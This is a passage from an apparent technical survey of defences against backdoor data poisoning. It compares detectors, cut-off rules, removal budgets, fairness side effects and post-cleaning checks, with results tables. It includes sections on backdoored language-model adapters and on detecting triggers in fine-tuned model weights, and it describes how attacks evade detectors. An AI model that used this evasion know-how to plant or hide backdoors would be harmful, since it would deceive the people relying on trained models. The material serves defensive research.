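The researchers also varied the amount of patch poison. These are AUROC values, and the last column uses LID alone as the score.

| Poisoned share of the dataset | Poisoned images per batch | $d_k$ | SLOF | DAO | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
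| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.649 | 0.012 |
| 10%, with $k = 256$ | 205 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

If a batch contains enough poisoned images, a poisoned image's nearest neighbours can also be poisoned. SLOF and DAO then compare it with samples that are just as isolated, so its score falls towards 1. Raising $k$ above the number of poisoned images per batch brings clean images back into the comparison. However, the number of poisoned images alone does not determine when detection fails. A batch already contained more than 16 of them when 1% of the data was poisoned, yet detection stayed almost perfect until that share reached 10%.

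LID is unsafe to use by itself because it ranked the poisoned samples highest at a poisoning rate of 0.01% but lowest at rates of 1% and above. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate wouldn't know whether to remove the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring samples.

### Cost and filtering at millions of samples

Scoring CC3M took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two older detection methods on the same hardware. These times exclude training CLIP on the suspect data, which took about 100 processor-hours for each attack, or roughly a day on four processors. Training on CC12M, a larger dataset, took about 400 processor-hours. Detection results on CC12M were similar to those on CC3M for most attacks, but DAO's AUROC for clean-label poison fell from 0.97 to 0.90.

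The researchers then removed the 10% of CC3M with the highest DAO scores and trained CLIP again. The attack success rate fell below 1% for seven of the nine attacks. It was 9.6% for a trigger that applies a colour filter and 15% for the attack with several targets. ImageNet accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, although it was only about 17% before the removal.

Removing so many images did little harm partly because some of them were useless. One common type was a placeholder that reads "this image is no longer available", still paired with the original caption. The top-ranked images also included a birthday cake that appeared 798 times with the same caption. The researchers suspected it acted as an accidental trigger. From their own model, they recovered a cake-like pattern that made the model match 92% of ImageNet pictures to the cake's caption. On a public model trained on CC12M,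 a similar pattern worked 99% of the time. Patterns produced the same way for "great white shark" worked only 45% and 13% of the time, which suggests the models had learned something unusual about the cake.

### Later tests on image-text data

Two papers from 2026 report weaker results for density scores. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tested DAO on 500,000 CC3M pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. DAO found 68% to 94% of the poison across 11 attacks. It did worst on the paper's own attack, whose poisoned images lie close to clean images of the target class and so violate the assumption that poison is isolated. The results do not include a false positive rate, so it is unclear how many clean images DAO also flagged.

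*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a far worse result for a method called Detect-CLIP, apparently the density detector from the 2025 CLIP experiments. Over 19 attacks, it found an average of 7.4% of the poisoned samples and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. For a patch trigger, it found 4.8% of the poisoned samples and flagged 5.0% of the clean ones, no better than random selection.

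The choice of encoder may explain the difference. Li and colleagues study defenders who filter the data before training a model on it. If they computed the density scores with an encoder that had never learned the trigger, there would be no reason to expect poisoned images to score differently from clean ones.

Their own method is closer to a vote among neighbours, adapted to captions. It finds the ten images most similar to image $i$ and measures how well its caption agrees with theirs:

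$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N_{10}(i)} \langle t_i, t_j \rangle,$$

where $t_i$ and $t_j$ are caption vectors of length one. A low value means that similar images have different captions. The method also makes the comparison in the other direction, from similar captions to their images, and combines both results with four other measures, including how often a phrase recurs in the dataset. All the vectors come from a fixed, public CLIP model.

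Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard found 98.4% of the poison on average and flagged 5.4% of the clean samples. When Li and colleagues left out both directions of the neighbour comparison, the attack success rate after filtering was between 34% and 100% on five attacks, compared with at most 3.2% for the full method. This is some evidence that neighbours in an independent encoder can expose mismatched poison, though the test did not use the comparison alone.

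TraceGuard has serious weaknesses too. Li and colleagues tested it on the *BadCLIP++* attack with varying amounts of poison, and it missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. Attackers of web datasets are likely to use such low rates, and the density scores had worked on other attacks at 0.01%. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the samples in clean datasets from a single source, and 20% of those in a clean mixture of sources. It found 91% of the poison from one text-based attack, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time after retraining.

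## Deciding what to remove and checking the result

Every method described so far scores either each sample or each class. The defender still has to decide which scores are high enough to indicate poisoning, usually without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared twelve earlier methods. Nine required the user to set a cut-off, and the other three needed clean samples instead.

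Their own method scores each image and uses a fixed cut-off of zero. It keeps the part of the image selected by a learned mask and multiplies the pixel values by each whole number from 2 to 12. It adds a point each time the network's prediction stays the same and subtracts one each time it changes. A trigger tends to keep the prediction the same, so a positive score suggests poison. The user doesn't have to choose a threshold, but the method assumes that the prediction stays the same at six or more of the eleven multipliers for poisoned images and at fewer than six for clean ones.

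### Ways to set a cut-off

A defender has four main ways to decide which samples to remove. A fixed budget removes a set number of the highest-scoring samples. A percentile rule removes any sample that scores higher than, say, 95% of samples known to be clean. A histogram rule sets the cutoff at a natural break between low and high scores. A median-based rule flags values that lie many median absolute deviations (MADs) from the median.

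In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested several cut-offs against an attack that changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels but no images. They scored each image by how many of its 20 nearest neighbours have a different label, using vectors from DINOv2, a public encoder trained without labels. The table shows the results for a backdoor that makes the model classify dogs as cats. The last two rows assume that the false positive rate was exactly as intended.

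| Cut-off | Poison found | Images removed | Share of removed images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the neighbours disagree | 67.7% | 2,728 | 37% |
| Histogram split | 95.7% | 5,917 | 24% |
| 1,000 clean images, 2% false positives | 38.8% | about 1,550 | 37% |
| 1,000 clean images, 5% false positives | 81.9% | about 3,650 | 34% |

The first rule's results depend on the classes involved. It found 91.3% of the poison when the backdoor made the model classify trucks as deer, but cats and dogs look alike, so a mislabelled dog often has real cats among its neighbours.

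The histogram rule was Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups so that scores within each group vary as little as possible. It found the most poison but also removed about 4,500 clean images. It will split any set of scores that aren't all equal, including those from a clean dataset, so a split is not evidence of an attack.

A cut-off set at a percentile of clean scores does not depend on the amount of poison. With a cut-off at the 98th percentile, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* (2025) reports full detection at every poisoning rate tested. But the percentile is only an estimate. *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which screens prompts to language models, used the 95th percentile of about 100 clean prompts and got false positive rates of 5% to 8% on other clean prompts. Only about five scores lay above that cut-off, so chance could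 explain the excess over the expected 5%.

Median-based rules usually pick out classes rather than samples, so the defender needs a second cut-off to choose samples within a class. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* gives a confidence of at least $1-10^{-9}$ for any class whose index exceeds 7.39. That figure depends on the statistic following a normal distribution in clean classes and on the defender knowing that distribution's centre and spread. With ten classes, the defender has to estimate both from ten numbers. SCAn, which uses the same kind of rule, flagged some clean classes in tests by Wang and colleagues.

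The defender can also filter the data in two stages. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a loose first filter that keeps nearly all the poison among the suspects, followed by clustering to recover the clean samples. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses the fact that networks usually learn poisoned samples more easily than clean ones, though no fixed loss threshold separates them precisely. It trains a strongly backdoored network on the samples with the lowest loss, which contain a higher share of poison, and uses that network as a reference to find the rest. Both methods tolerate an inaccurate first stage, but neither can catch poison that the first stage missed unless a later stage checks the whole dataset again.

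### Working out a removal budget

Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples from every class. Suppose a defender expects 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The defender would then remove 750 images per class, or 7,500 in total. If the dataset does contain 500 poisoned images and the method finds them all, 6.7% of the removed images are poisoned and the other 7,000 are clean.

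Hayase and colleagues identify the target class first, which cuts the number of samples removed to 750, of which up to two thirds are poisoned. This reduction depends on choosing the right class.

Guessing too low is more dangerous than guessing too high. If the target class contains $m$ poisoned samples and the defender expects $g$ and removes $1.5g$, at least $m - 1.5g$ will remain, however good the ranking is. With 500 poisoned images and a guess of 200, at least 200 remain, which is often enough for a working backdoor. With 50 poisoned images and a guess of 500, the defender can remove them all but loses at least 700 clean images. No safe number of leftover images is known. In one of the 2018 runs, 57 did no harm, but 77 kept a backdoor working in a later test.

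Methods that calibrate their scores within each class work badly when a defender instead ranks the whole dataset together and removes the highest-scoring samples from any class. When Dey and Islam used SPECTRE to remove 2,728 images from the entire dog-and-cat dataset, 2,372 of them came from outside the class that held nearly all the poison. It found 23% of the poison, compared with 81% when it removed the same number of images from that class alone.

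Dey and Islam also counted the clean images that each method removes when it catches at least 90% of the poison. For trucks labelled "deer", with equal shares removed from every class, SPECTRE removed 8,555 clean images, activation clustering 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145. A simpler score removed only 69. It compares an image's DINOv2 vector with the average vector of each class and measures how much better another class fits than the labelled one. Choosing the cut-offs required knowing which images were poisoned, so these counts measure how well each method ranks images rather than what a defender would achieve. The simpler score would also do little against clean-label poison.

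Removing thousands of images lowered accuracy slightly. After SPECTRE removed 10,000 images, the retrained network classified 90.9% of test images correctly, compared with 92.2% after the simpler score removed 2,981 images and 92.6% for a network trained on the correct labels. Both filters reduced the attack success rate to 1% or less.

### When poisoned samples are rare

CIFAR-10 experiments often poison several per cent of a class, but the poisoned share of a large collected dataset may be far smaller. Suppose that 250 of a million samples are poisoned, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags about 247 poisoned samples and 9,998 clean ones, so about 2.4% of the flagged samples are poisoned.

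If $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the whole dataset, the poisoned share of the flagged samples is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For half of the flagged samples to be poisoned, the false positive rate has to be about as low as $\pi$ itself, which here means one clean sample in 4,000. The lowest average rate that Yang and colleagues reported for SCR was 0.2%. At that rate, the detector would still flag about 2,000 clean samples, and only 11% of its list would be poison.

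This makes human review slow. In the first case, a reviewer has to look at about 41 samples for each poisoned one. At a minute per sample, the whole list takes 171 hours. The reviewer may also miss clean-label poison. Review is more practical if the defender first groups similar suspects, as Chen and colleagues did with their stop signs.

A much less accurate list is good enough for automatic removal. Deleting everything the detector flags removes about 1% of the data and leaves two or three poisoned samples on average. But the same detector would flag 10,000 samples in a clean dataset, so the list is poor evidence of an attack and doesn't justify accusing a supplier.

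Losing a random 1% of the data would rarely matter. But outlier detectors choose the samples that least resemble the others, so a detector with a false positive rate of 1% could remove every member of a group that makes up 1% of the data.

### Who loses data to the filter

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on two image datasets. The first, Waterbirds, contains land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and its smallest group is water birds on land. The second was a tenth of CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that the network had to classify as blond or not, and its smallest group is blond men.

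The EPIc filter repeatedly removes samples whose gradients are isolated from the others during training. When tested, it removed samples from the smallest group about as fast as it removed the poison, and much faster than samples from the large groups. By the time it had removed most of the poison, it had also removed most of the smallest group.

The harm was measured by comparing the ordinary filter with a version prevented from removing under-represented samples. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately.

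| Dataset and attack | Worst group, samples protected | Worst group, ordinary filter | Overall, samples protected | Overall, ordinary filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one subgroup | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, attack on five images | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

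Only the CelebA difference is clearly larger than the variation between the three training runs, but all four are in the same direction. On CelebA, accuracy for the worst group fell by 14 percentage points, a loss that was not visible in overall accuracy. Removing the under-represented images also barely improved security, because the backdoor worked at most 0.3% of the time whether they were removed or kept.

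EPIc uses gradients, so these figures do not directly describe the methods that score representations. A second experiment is more relevant because it uses GEORGE, a training method that clusters the representations within each class and gives small clusters more weight to help neglected groups. On the backdoored Waterbirds data, its smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the poisoned images and 93.4% of the water birds on land, but only 12.5% of the images from the largest groups. Activation clustering would probably treat such a cluster as poison. The attack was a hard case because the poisoned images had the same label as the smallest group.

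Clean reference data may not solve the problem. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 1,000 clean images contains about ten of its members, and all ten could lie above a cut-off at the 95th percentile. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggested a reference set with equal numbers from each group but did not test one. They also combined EPIc with methods that protect small groups. A filter strict enough to stop the attack removed too many minority samples for those methods to help. With a more lenient filter, the methods amplified the remaining poison. *FR-Train* (2020) reports a similar conflict in data on criminal reoffending and incomes, where cleaning the data before fairness training sometimes reduced both accuracy and fairness.

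*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes scoring samples separately within each combination of label and group, so that a small group doesn't look unusual just because it differs from a large one. The defender has to know which group each sample belongs to. The defender then tries several removals and keeps the one that gives the best accuracy and fairness on clean validation data.

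### Why a detection score is not enough

Researchers often rank detectors by AUROC. Dey and Islam compared this ranking with the attack success rate after retraining. For the dog-and-cat backdoor, they removed the same number of images, 2,728, with each score:

| Score | AUROC | Attack success after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among neighbours | 0.967 | 53.6% | 90.5% |
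| Confident Learning, a standard label-error detector | 0.959 | 67.3% | 90.6% |
| Comparison with class averages | 0.951 | 25.7% | 92.0% |

The score with the lowest AUROC gave the safest network. AUROC depends on the order of all 50,000 images, while this removal affects only the top 5%. A detector can rank most clean images near the bottom and still put too many of the others in the top 5%. Precision within the planned removal budget is therefore more useful, though like AUROC it requires knowing which images are poisoned.

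Catching more poison doesn't always weaken the backdoor in proportion. Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who chose labels to evade one of the scores. One filter caught 45% of that poison and another caught 28%, but the attack success rates differed by only about two percentage points, too small a gap to tell the filters apart in three runs. Both filters left more than half the poison behind, however, and near-complete removal did stop the attack in the truck-and-deer test.

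Comparing a filter with random removal helps avoid overestimating how well the filter detects poison. In an experiment described in *Witches' Brew* (2020), an outlier filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned, but removing the same number at random would have caught 200.

### Checking the new network without knowing the trigger

In practice, a defender does not have the trigger and so cannot measure the attack success rate. Ordinary accuracy does not reliably reveal a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports accuracy between 94.5% and 96.8% for small add-ons to a language model, both clean ones and ones with a backdoor that worked almost every time. The defender therefore has to rely on indirect checks, which little research has tested on cleaned datasets.

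One way to check the result is to train a new network on the cleaned data and score the samples again. If a distinct group of outliers no longer appears, the filter probably removed it. It also helps to score the remaining samples with the old network, which has learned the backdoor and may still represent leftover poison differently from clean samples. A filter with a fixed removal budget will always remove more samples when run again, so those removals don't show that poison remains. A method that could not detect the poison the first time will probably miss it again.

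The removed samples can also serve as a test set. If they include trucks with the trigger and the label "deer", the new network should classify them as trucks. If it still classifies many of them as deer, either the filter removed real deer or the new network still has the backdoor, and looking at the images should show which. The test does not work for clean-label poison, because a network without the backdoor would give those images the same label. Chen and colleagues used a similar test to judge clusters.

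A stronger check is to add known poison to a copy of the data and run the whole procedure. The defender can then count how many planted samples the filter finds, retrain, and measure the success rate of the planted trigger. If the filter finds all 100 planted samples, the true miss rate for that kind of poison is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. However, a method that selects only one target class may select the class targeted by the planted poison and ignore the one targeted by the real poison, so the defender should still clean the original data in a separate run.

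The result may not hold for other poison. In Dey and Islam's tests of one attack, the same score and cut-off found 91% of the poison for one pair of classes and 68% for another. A useful test therefore covers different classes, triggers and amounts of poison, and includes the worst result as well as the average.

Choosing backdoor targets at random can help to rule out coincidental matches. *DyePack* (2025) uses planted backdoors to detect whether a language model has trained on a benchmark's test questions. It assigns each of $B$ triggers a target chosen at random from $K$ possible answers. A model that was not trained on the test questions matches each target with probability $1/K$, so its number of matches follows a binomial distribution. With eight triggers and ten possible targets, such a model has a 0.5% chance of matching four or more. A defender could use the same calculation to tell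 whether planted backdoors have survived filtering or the new network is matching a few targets by chance.

Comparing several detectors is useful if they make different mistakes. In the example with a million samples, suppose two detectors have the same error rates but err independently. Their lists would share about 245 poisoned samples and 100 clean ones, so 71% of the shared samples would be poison, compared with 2.4% of the samples on one list. Real detectors are unlikely to be independent, because both may flag the same unusual but legitimate sample.

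Detectors that use the same network can also miss the same poison. In Dey and Islam's tests on the dog-and-cat backdoor, four label-based scores all did poorly with the network trained on the poisoned labels and improved greatly with DINOv2. For activation clustering, which ignores labels within a class, AUROC in the target class instead fell from 0.903 with the poisoned network to 0.122 with DINOv2. This is another reason to use both kinds of network, as Xu and colleagues did.

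A defender can also look for a backdoor in the new network's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test for fine-tuned language models that flagged every backdoor in the study, using a cut-off set on clean models. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because those two had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, but rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms. For one model family, the cut-off relied on a single clean model. Defenders should set the cut-off on clean models trained in the same way as the model being tested.

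### A checklist for judging a cleaned dataset

An auditor who receives a claim that a dataset has been cleaned can work through these steps:

1. Establish which kinds of attack the claim covers, including clean-label poison and triggers with several target classes, and the smallest amount of poison it covers.
2. Check which network and layer supplied the representations, and whether that network had learned from the suspect data.
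3. Find out how the defender chose the cut-off. Reject any detection rate that relied on knowing the true amount of poison or the target class, unless the defender would have that information in practice.
4. Count the removed samples by class and, where possible, by group. Inspect a random selection as well as the highest-scoring ones.
5. Repeat the procedure with planted poison that the defender did not choose, and compare the results with random removal of the same number of samples from each class.
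6. Retrain from random initial weights and measure the planted trigger's success rate. Compare it with the rate for a network that never saw the planted poison, since ordinary mistakes can keep it above zero. In Dey and Islam's tests, a network trained on correct labels still classified 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats.
7. Score the cleaned data again with a second detector that uses a different network, and investigate any group that it finds.
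8. Compare worst-group accuracy before and after cleaning, as well as overall accuracy.

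## Where the methods fail and how they compare in the same tests

Every method described so far depends on conditions that a defender cannot check directly, such as how much poison the data contain. The table lists the five that matter most. When one of these conditions does not hold, the method usually gives no warning and still returns a list of suspect samples, most of which are clean.

| Assumption | Methods that need it | What breaks it | How the failure shows |
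|---|---|---|---|
| A class contains enough poison of one kind, but less than half | Spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering, SCAn | A handful of poisoned samples, several triggers, or a class that is mostly poison | Clean samples get the highest scores |
| The poison shifts the representations by a lot compared with clean variation | All of them, though whitening and clean references help | A varied class or a weak shift | The removed samples contain no more poison than a random selection |
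| Only one or a few classes are targets | SCAn, SCR, the second stage of Beatrix, SPECTRE's choice of class | Many target classes | No class stands out, or the method cleans only one of them |
| Classes have similar sizes | Mainly methods that compare classes | One class much larger than the rest | Missed poison, or false alarms in the large class |
| The network has learned the trigger | All methods that read a network trained on the suspect data | A frozen encoder, short training or a weak backdoor | Poisoned samples look like clean ones |

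### Too little poison, or too much

The SPECTRE experiments showed that plain SVD fails when a class contains few poisoned samples, but detection can also fail when a class contains too many. In Tamang's tests on CIFAR-10, activation clustering found 92% of the poisoned samples when they made up 9% of the target class, 96% when they made up a third, and none when they made up half. Tamang attributes the last result to the poisoned share being well above the method's cut-off. Spectral signatures performed close to chance when half the class was poisoned, so combining the two methods did not help.

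Combining the two methods worked well when less of the data was poisoned, since every image that both flagged was poisoned. But two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 produced 1,731 and 1,499 false alarms among 50,000 images, which Tamang could not explain.

A large share of poison can also make a failed method look successful. Yang and colleagues ran SPECTRE on CIFAR-100 with 2,500 poisoned images and gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. Against a patch trigger, it found 83% of the poison. But the target class had only 500 clean images, so removing 2,500 of its 3,000 images at random would also have caught about 83%. SPECTRE removed about 430 of the 500 clean images in the target class, but its false positive rate was only 0.9% because the rate was calculated over the clean images in all 100 classes.

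On Tiny ImageNet, with 1,000 poisoned and 500 clean images in the target class, SPECTRE removed half the poison and nearly all the clean images in two tests. The poisoned images outnumbered the clean ones, so SPECTRE's robust estimator probably treated them as the clean data.

### A shift that is small compared with clean variation

Tran and colleagues expected a strong signal in the representations because the attacks they studied changed the labels. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash tested spectral signatures on clean-label poison with no visible trigger in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2020). Each target class had 800 clean and 100 poisoned images. They applied the method only to the poisoned class and removed the 135 images with the highest scores.

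The method removed no poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs of classes, and removed 55 and 8 in the other two, for a total of 63. Random removal would have caught about 15 per pair, or 150 in total. In the eight pairs where the method removed only clean images, the poisoned share of the remaining data rose from 11% to 13%.

Saha and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of separation between the poisoned and clean images. But that alone would make the method about as good as random removal, and it did worse. The poisoned images were probably closer to the class mean, along the direction the method used, than most clean images were.

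Poisoned samples can sometimes be detected even when their labels are correct. In tests by Yang and colleagues, SPECTRE found at least 97% of the poison from three of four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, although it was given the target class and the amount of poison. Attacks designed to make poisoned and clean samples hard to separate in the model's representations have reduced detection by this whole family of methods.

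### Many target classes and unequal class sizes

The two 2026 comparisons described below use only attacks with a single target class, so they don't test the attacks with many target classes that can defeat methods such as SCAn.

Class sizes also affect detection. SCAn's statistic is a sum over the samples in a class, so a very large clean class could look extreme just because of its size. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve earlier defences on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10. It kept one class at full size, made the other nine up to 200 times smaller, and relabelled poisoned images from the small classes as the large class. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each method found when the trigger was a simple pattern and when it was an image blended faintly into the picture. All the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time.

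| Size of the large class relative to the others | Spectral signatures, pattern | Spectral signatures, blended | Activation clustering, pattern | Activation clustering, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 93.1% | 91.8% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| 2 times | 55.6% | 57.9% | 56.1% | 42.7% |
| 10 times | 35.2% | 37.7% | 50.8% | 34.1% |
| 100 times | 29.7% | 29.5% | 39.2% | 21.2% |
| 200 times | 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

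Lin and colleagues argue that large classes dominate the statistics these methods use, while small classes give noisy estimates. This does not fully explain the result for spectral signatures, because that method analyses each class separately and the target here was the large class, which had plenty of data.

The number of poisoned images may matter more. At a ratio of 200, the dataset shrinks from 50,000 images to about 5,200. At the 0.3% poisoning rate used in several of the paper's other tests, the balanced dataset would contain 150 poisoned images and the smallest one only about 16. The target class stays the same size, so its poisoned share would fall from 2.9% to 0.3%. Under Tran and colleagues' condition, the gap between the clean and poisoned means would then have to be about three times as large.

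Lin and colleagues partly blame the very low number of poisoned samples. Separating the two effects would require shrinking the other classes while keeping the number of poisoned images in the large class fixed. The result still matters to defenders because an unbalanced dataset can be easier to attack as well as harder to clean. At that 0.3% rate, the simple backdoor worked 100% of the time even at a ratio of 200.

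The paper's own method, RPP, adds random noise to an image three times and measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change. They change less for a poisoned image because the trigger keeps the prediction stable. RPP sets its cut-off using 100 clean images. It performed better than the older methods, but still raised many false alarms. At a ratio of 200, it detected 83.3% of the images poisoned with the simple pattern and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the clean images. With 16 poisoned images, that would mean about 13 correct detections and 750 false alarms.

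### A network that has not learned the trigger

Earlier tests showed that detection can fail with a frozen encoder, even when the backdoor works. Training too briefly can also weaken detection. On balanced CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues found that the backdoor worked 83% of the time after 20 epochs and 99% after 100. Over the same period, RPP's detection rate rose from 88% to 98.5%, and its false positive rate fell from 9.8% to 4.5%. RPP uses the network's outputs rather than its hidden vectors, but both depend on what the network has learned.

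Even a fully trained network may not learn the trigger from every poisoned sample. Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, examined the poisoned images that their detector, Telltale, missed. Telltale missed 67 images with an image-warping trigger, including 40 that the network did not assign to the target class. It missed 14 images with a sample-specific trigger, including nine that the network did not assign to the target class.

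Missed samples like these may do little harm in the network whose representations were used for detection. But a different network trained on the same data might learn from them, so a defender should not assume they are harmless.

SCR's detection rate varied little with architecture. Yang and colleagues ran it on four image networks, and the rate averaged at least 98.9% for each network on each dataset.

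### Whether a trigger differs from an ordinary feature

The failures described so far come from the methods' particular assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues, who planted the backdoor with cats in hats, argue that even a better method would need some assumptions. Robust statistics can identify outliers because it assumes something about the clean data, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

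They support this with examples rather than a formal proof, and they do not conclude that detection is impossible. They argue that each assumption gives attackers a way to defeat the defence that relies on it. For example, some defences assume that the trigger is small, so an attacker can evade them by using a large one.

Their alternative is to assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on samples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ other samples with that feature are in the training data. The output here is the margin by which the network favours a sample's own label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

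$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because a few pictures of it quickly improve the network's accuracy on that breed, while grass is a weak feature because more pictures containing it change little. A successful backdoor should be strong, because the network does not give triggered images the target label until poisoned samples are added to its training set, and then it does so reliably. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

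### Testing for the strongest feature

The test has to find the strongest feature without knowing what it looks like. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From these, they estimated how much including any one training image changes the output on any other. These estimates form a matrix $W$. Images that share a trigger strongly support one another, so the test looks for a set of $p$ images, marked by ones in a vector $v$, that maximises

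$$\left(\frac{v}{p} - \frac{\mathbf{1}-v}{n-p}\right)^{\!\top} W\,v .$$

For each image in a chosen set, the method takes the average influence on it of the images in the set, minus the average influence of those outside it, and adds up the differences. An exact search for the best set would take too long, so the algorithm starts from a random set and swaps images in and out while the total improves. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several set sizes and gives each image a score based on how often it ends up in the final set.

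Khaddaj and colleagues first checked the assumption using the known poison. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97 for seven of eight attacks, but 0.61 for the eighth. In that attack, half the dataset already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the estimated strength was close to zero. Training each network on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.99.

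This shows a weakness in the argument for the assumption. A successful backdoor must have a large effect at some number of poisoned samples, but the test measures the effect only near the number in its random subsets. Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

When the algorithm had to find the poison on its own, its AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. The next table shows how accurately new networks classified triggered images after each defence, so higher is better. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier method, assumes that training on poisoned samples does not improve accuracy on clean ones.

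| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poison | 19.9% | 19.7% | 20.2% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | – | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Wrong labels, 1.5%, second attack | 49.6% | 48.9% | 45.3% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5%, second attack | 10.7% | 10.8% | – | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
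| Clean labels, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 80.7% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Clean labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean labels, simpler attack, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Clean labels, simpler attack, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 52.3% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new method worked against all eight attacks, while the three representation-based methods often failed. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better on the first six but much worse on the last. The new method lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points because it always removed at least 10% of the data. It also involved training 100,000 networks to clean one dataset, which few defenders could do.

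### What a defender already knows

One reply is that real defenders know something about their data. They may have trusted samples, records of who supplied each image, or enough understanding of the task to know that one coloured pixel should not change an image's class from truck to deer.

This reply is consistent with the argument, since such knowledge is the kind of assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues consider necessary. How much the knowledge helps depends on the trigger. A defender who knows what trucks look like can spot a picture wrongly labelled "truck", but not a poisoned picture of a cat in a hat that is correctly labelled "cat". Trusted cat pictures would help if none of them showed hats, though a method that relied on this would also flag genuine pictures of cats in hats. Supplier records could show that all the hat pictures came from one new account, but the representations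 don't contain that information.

Some of the difficulty also disappears if the owner only wants a reliable model. A classifier that labels anything in a hat as a cat is faulty whether or not someone planned it, so the owner has a reason to fix it. Whether the feature was planted matters more when the owner is deciding whether to accuse a supplier.

### Two comparisons from 2026

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison under shared conditions, evaluating SCR in 30 tests with ten runs each.

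It also includes three methods not described above. Confusion training adds clean images with random labels to the training data, so that the network can't fit ordinary images but still fits poisoned ones. PSBD randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how its predictions change. AGPD uses the directions of gradients with respect to the activations.

Each cell gives the average true positive rate, then the average false positive rate. The last column counts the tests in which a method found at least 80% of the poisoned samples.

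| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Tests with 80% found, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 30 |
| Confusion training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% | 23 |
| SPECTRE, given the target class and amount of poison | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 19 |
| PSBD | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% | 18 |
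| AGPD | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% | 18 |
| SCAn | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% | 17 |
| Beatrix with sharpness-aware training | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% | 16 |
| Beatrix | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% | 14 |
| FLARE | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% | 13 |

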